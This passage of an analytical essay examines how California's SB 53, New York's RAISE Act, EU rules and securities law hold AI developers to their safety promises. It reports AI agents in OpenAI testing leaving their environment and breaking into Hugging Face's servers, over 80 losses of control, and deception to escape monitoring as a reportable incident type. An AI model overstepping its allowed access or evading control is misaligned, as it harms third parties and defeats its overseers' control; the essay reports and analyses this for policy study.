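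OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

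The investigation has still produced information that OpenAI had not volunteered. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, and OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 of those cases. Bonta complains that OpenAI still refuses to give details of most of them and has answered his subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts".

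It is less clear whether legal pressure changed what OpenAI did after the attack. On 3 August, fifteen other attorneys general warned OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told it to preserve its records and to stop tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could run them safely. Later that month, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). However, OpenAI had just found that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, which gave it a reason to pause apart from the letter.

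Bonta had already tried to bind OpenAI another way, by negotiating with it over its restructuring. In October 2025, he announced concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement itself may be more precise, but the promise as he summarised it is as generic as most launch posts, and a court would struggle to tell when OpenAI had broken it.

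### What SB 53 requires

California also has a law written for AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

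The words "comply with" in SB 53 give legal force to a document the company writes itself. The law also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Bing's insults, ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's sexualised images therefore fall outside the law.

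For a forecaster, the law's value depends on how much of what companies must write becomes public.

| Duty under SB 53 | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Reviewed at least yearly | Everyone |
| Publish and justify material changes to it | Within 30 days | Everyone |
| Report on each new model's risks and tests | By the day of release | Everyone, with permitted redactions |
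| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | State emergency officials |
| Summarise risks from internal use of models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | State emergency officials |

The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests. Outsiders may therefore learn nothing from a company's report about how it handled a critical incident, although the state can share summaries of what it receives.

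Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter companies this large, and notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue. At that rate it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which makes a breach more likely to be discovered, but legislators removed similar protection for contractors before passing the bill.

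### An attack the law did not cover

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the reporting duty. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, says companies must report events including a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

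Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether it did under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Nobody died, but the question is difficult partly because it is hard to decide what the test was designed to provoke. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

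OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, so if Snow is right, its disclosure can't be credited to SB 53's reporting duty. OpenAI may have expected Hugging Face to reveal the intrusion regardless. In August, it asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

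The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

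OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown that ability.

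Even if OpenAI is right that its rule depends on long-range autonomy, it is unclear whether the company complied. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On the critics' reading, autonomy doesn't matter and OpenAI broke its rule. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

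OpenAI published its interpretation with the model instead of waiting for someone to object, which counts in its favour. But if it had noticed the ambiguity before launch, it could have amended the framework first. Gallagher found that the safety report was inconsistent. OpenAI said in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

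If the critics are right, OpenAI could be liable under SB 53 for not complying with its framework, even if it said in good faith that it had complied. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, but the duty to comply is in a different subdivision, which has no such exception. Good faith might still reduce the fine.

California has not announced any action over the launch. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). When he sued OpenAI in November, he did not include SB 53 among the laws named on the first page of the complaint. The clearest public allegation that a company broke its own framework has gone ten months without an official answer, and the model went on sale during that time.

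Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary, so long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. Because of that freedom, the law could also lead companies to promise less.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said it would use to comply with that law and other regulations. It kept its existing Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which it said would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

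Gallagher criticises the compliance document as much thinner. She writes that it sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law obliges Anthropic to follow this vague document, but not the one that contains its detailed promises. This is more awkward for Anthropic because it had endorsed SB 53.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for separating the two. A company that had to treat every ambition as a legal duty would publish fewer of them, and voluntary goals can still help staff argue for safeguards. Threats also change quickly. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Gallagher, thinks SB 53 may be stronger because it leaves the technical standards to people who understand the technology. But readers need to know which document they are reading. Someone who saw that the law required Anthropic to follow its safety framework might assume this meant the better-known policy.

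SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could be liable for saying that it followed its voluntary policy when it did not. It is freer to change the policy, as it did in February 2026 when it removed its commitment to pause. Even if that commitment had been in the compliance document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days.

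SB 53 therefore makes it easier to see when a company rewrites a promise, but does not prevent the change. That is still better than what happened with corporate emissions targets that disappeared without announcement, although many did so despite disclosure laws.

### New York, Europe and shareholders

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all three laws. The White House asked it in March to pre-empt state AI laws, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive federal bill by mid-November,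 according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

The European Union uses a voluntary code backed by a binding law. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing and following its code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, so L could be large enough to outweigh the cost of delaying a launch.

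Securities law protects people who buy a company's shares, and it has applied fully to Anthropic's public statements since the company listed in November 2026. Anthropic can be liable for a material error in its offering documents even if the error was innocent. For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or was reckless.

Amodei, for example, announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining. If the company had secretly begun training, people who bought shares on the news might have a claim. But his statement that the delay would last at least six weeks described a plan, and the law gives companies considerable protection for such forecasts, especially when they come with suitable warnings.

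Statements made during an incident can be costly too. In 2012 BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle SEC charges over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It had told investors that 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, while its own data indicated a much higher rate. An AI company that played down a breach of its systems could face a similar case if the breach mattered to investors, but a chatbot insulting a few users probably wouldn't matter enough to them.

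### Effects on wording and on conduct

So far, liability seems to have changed what companies write more than how they handle incidents. SpaceX warned investors about Grok's permissive modes, and Anthropic warned them about how fast AI was accelerating its research, both in starker terms than the public had heard before. In Anthropic's case, faster progress could explain some of the difference. But companies have a strong legal reason to warn investors, and a warning doesn't commit the company to fix anything.

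There is less evidence that companies changed their conduct, and most of it comes from investigations. X corrected a flaw in its age checks when Ofcom raised it, and OpenAI gave Bonta's office a fuller count of its losses of control than it had given the public. In both cases, an official was asking about a particular problem. There is no comparable example of a company withdrawing or repairing a product because its published framework legally required it to.

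SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, though, and companies may have complied in ways outsiders cannot see. A company that delayed a launch to finish the safeguards in its framework would have little reason to announce it. Incident reports might show whether companies now handle incidents differently, but those reports go to state officials. The one dispute that could have established what "comply with" means has not reached a court.
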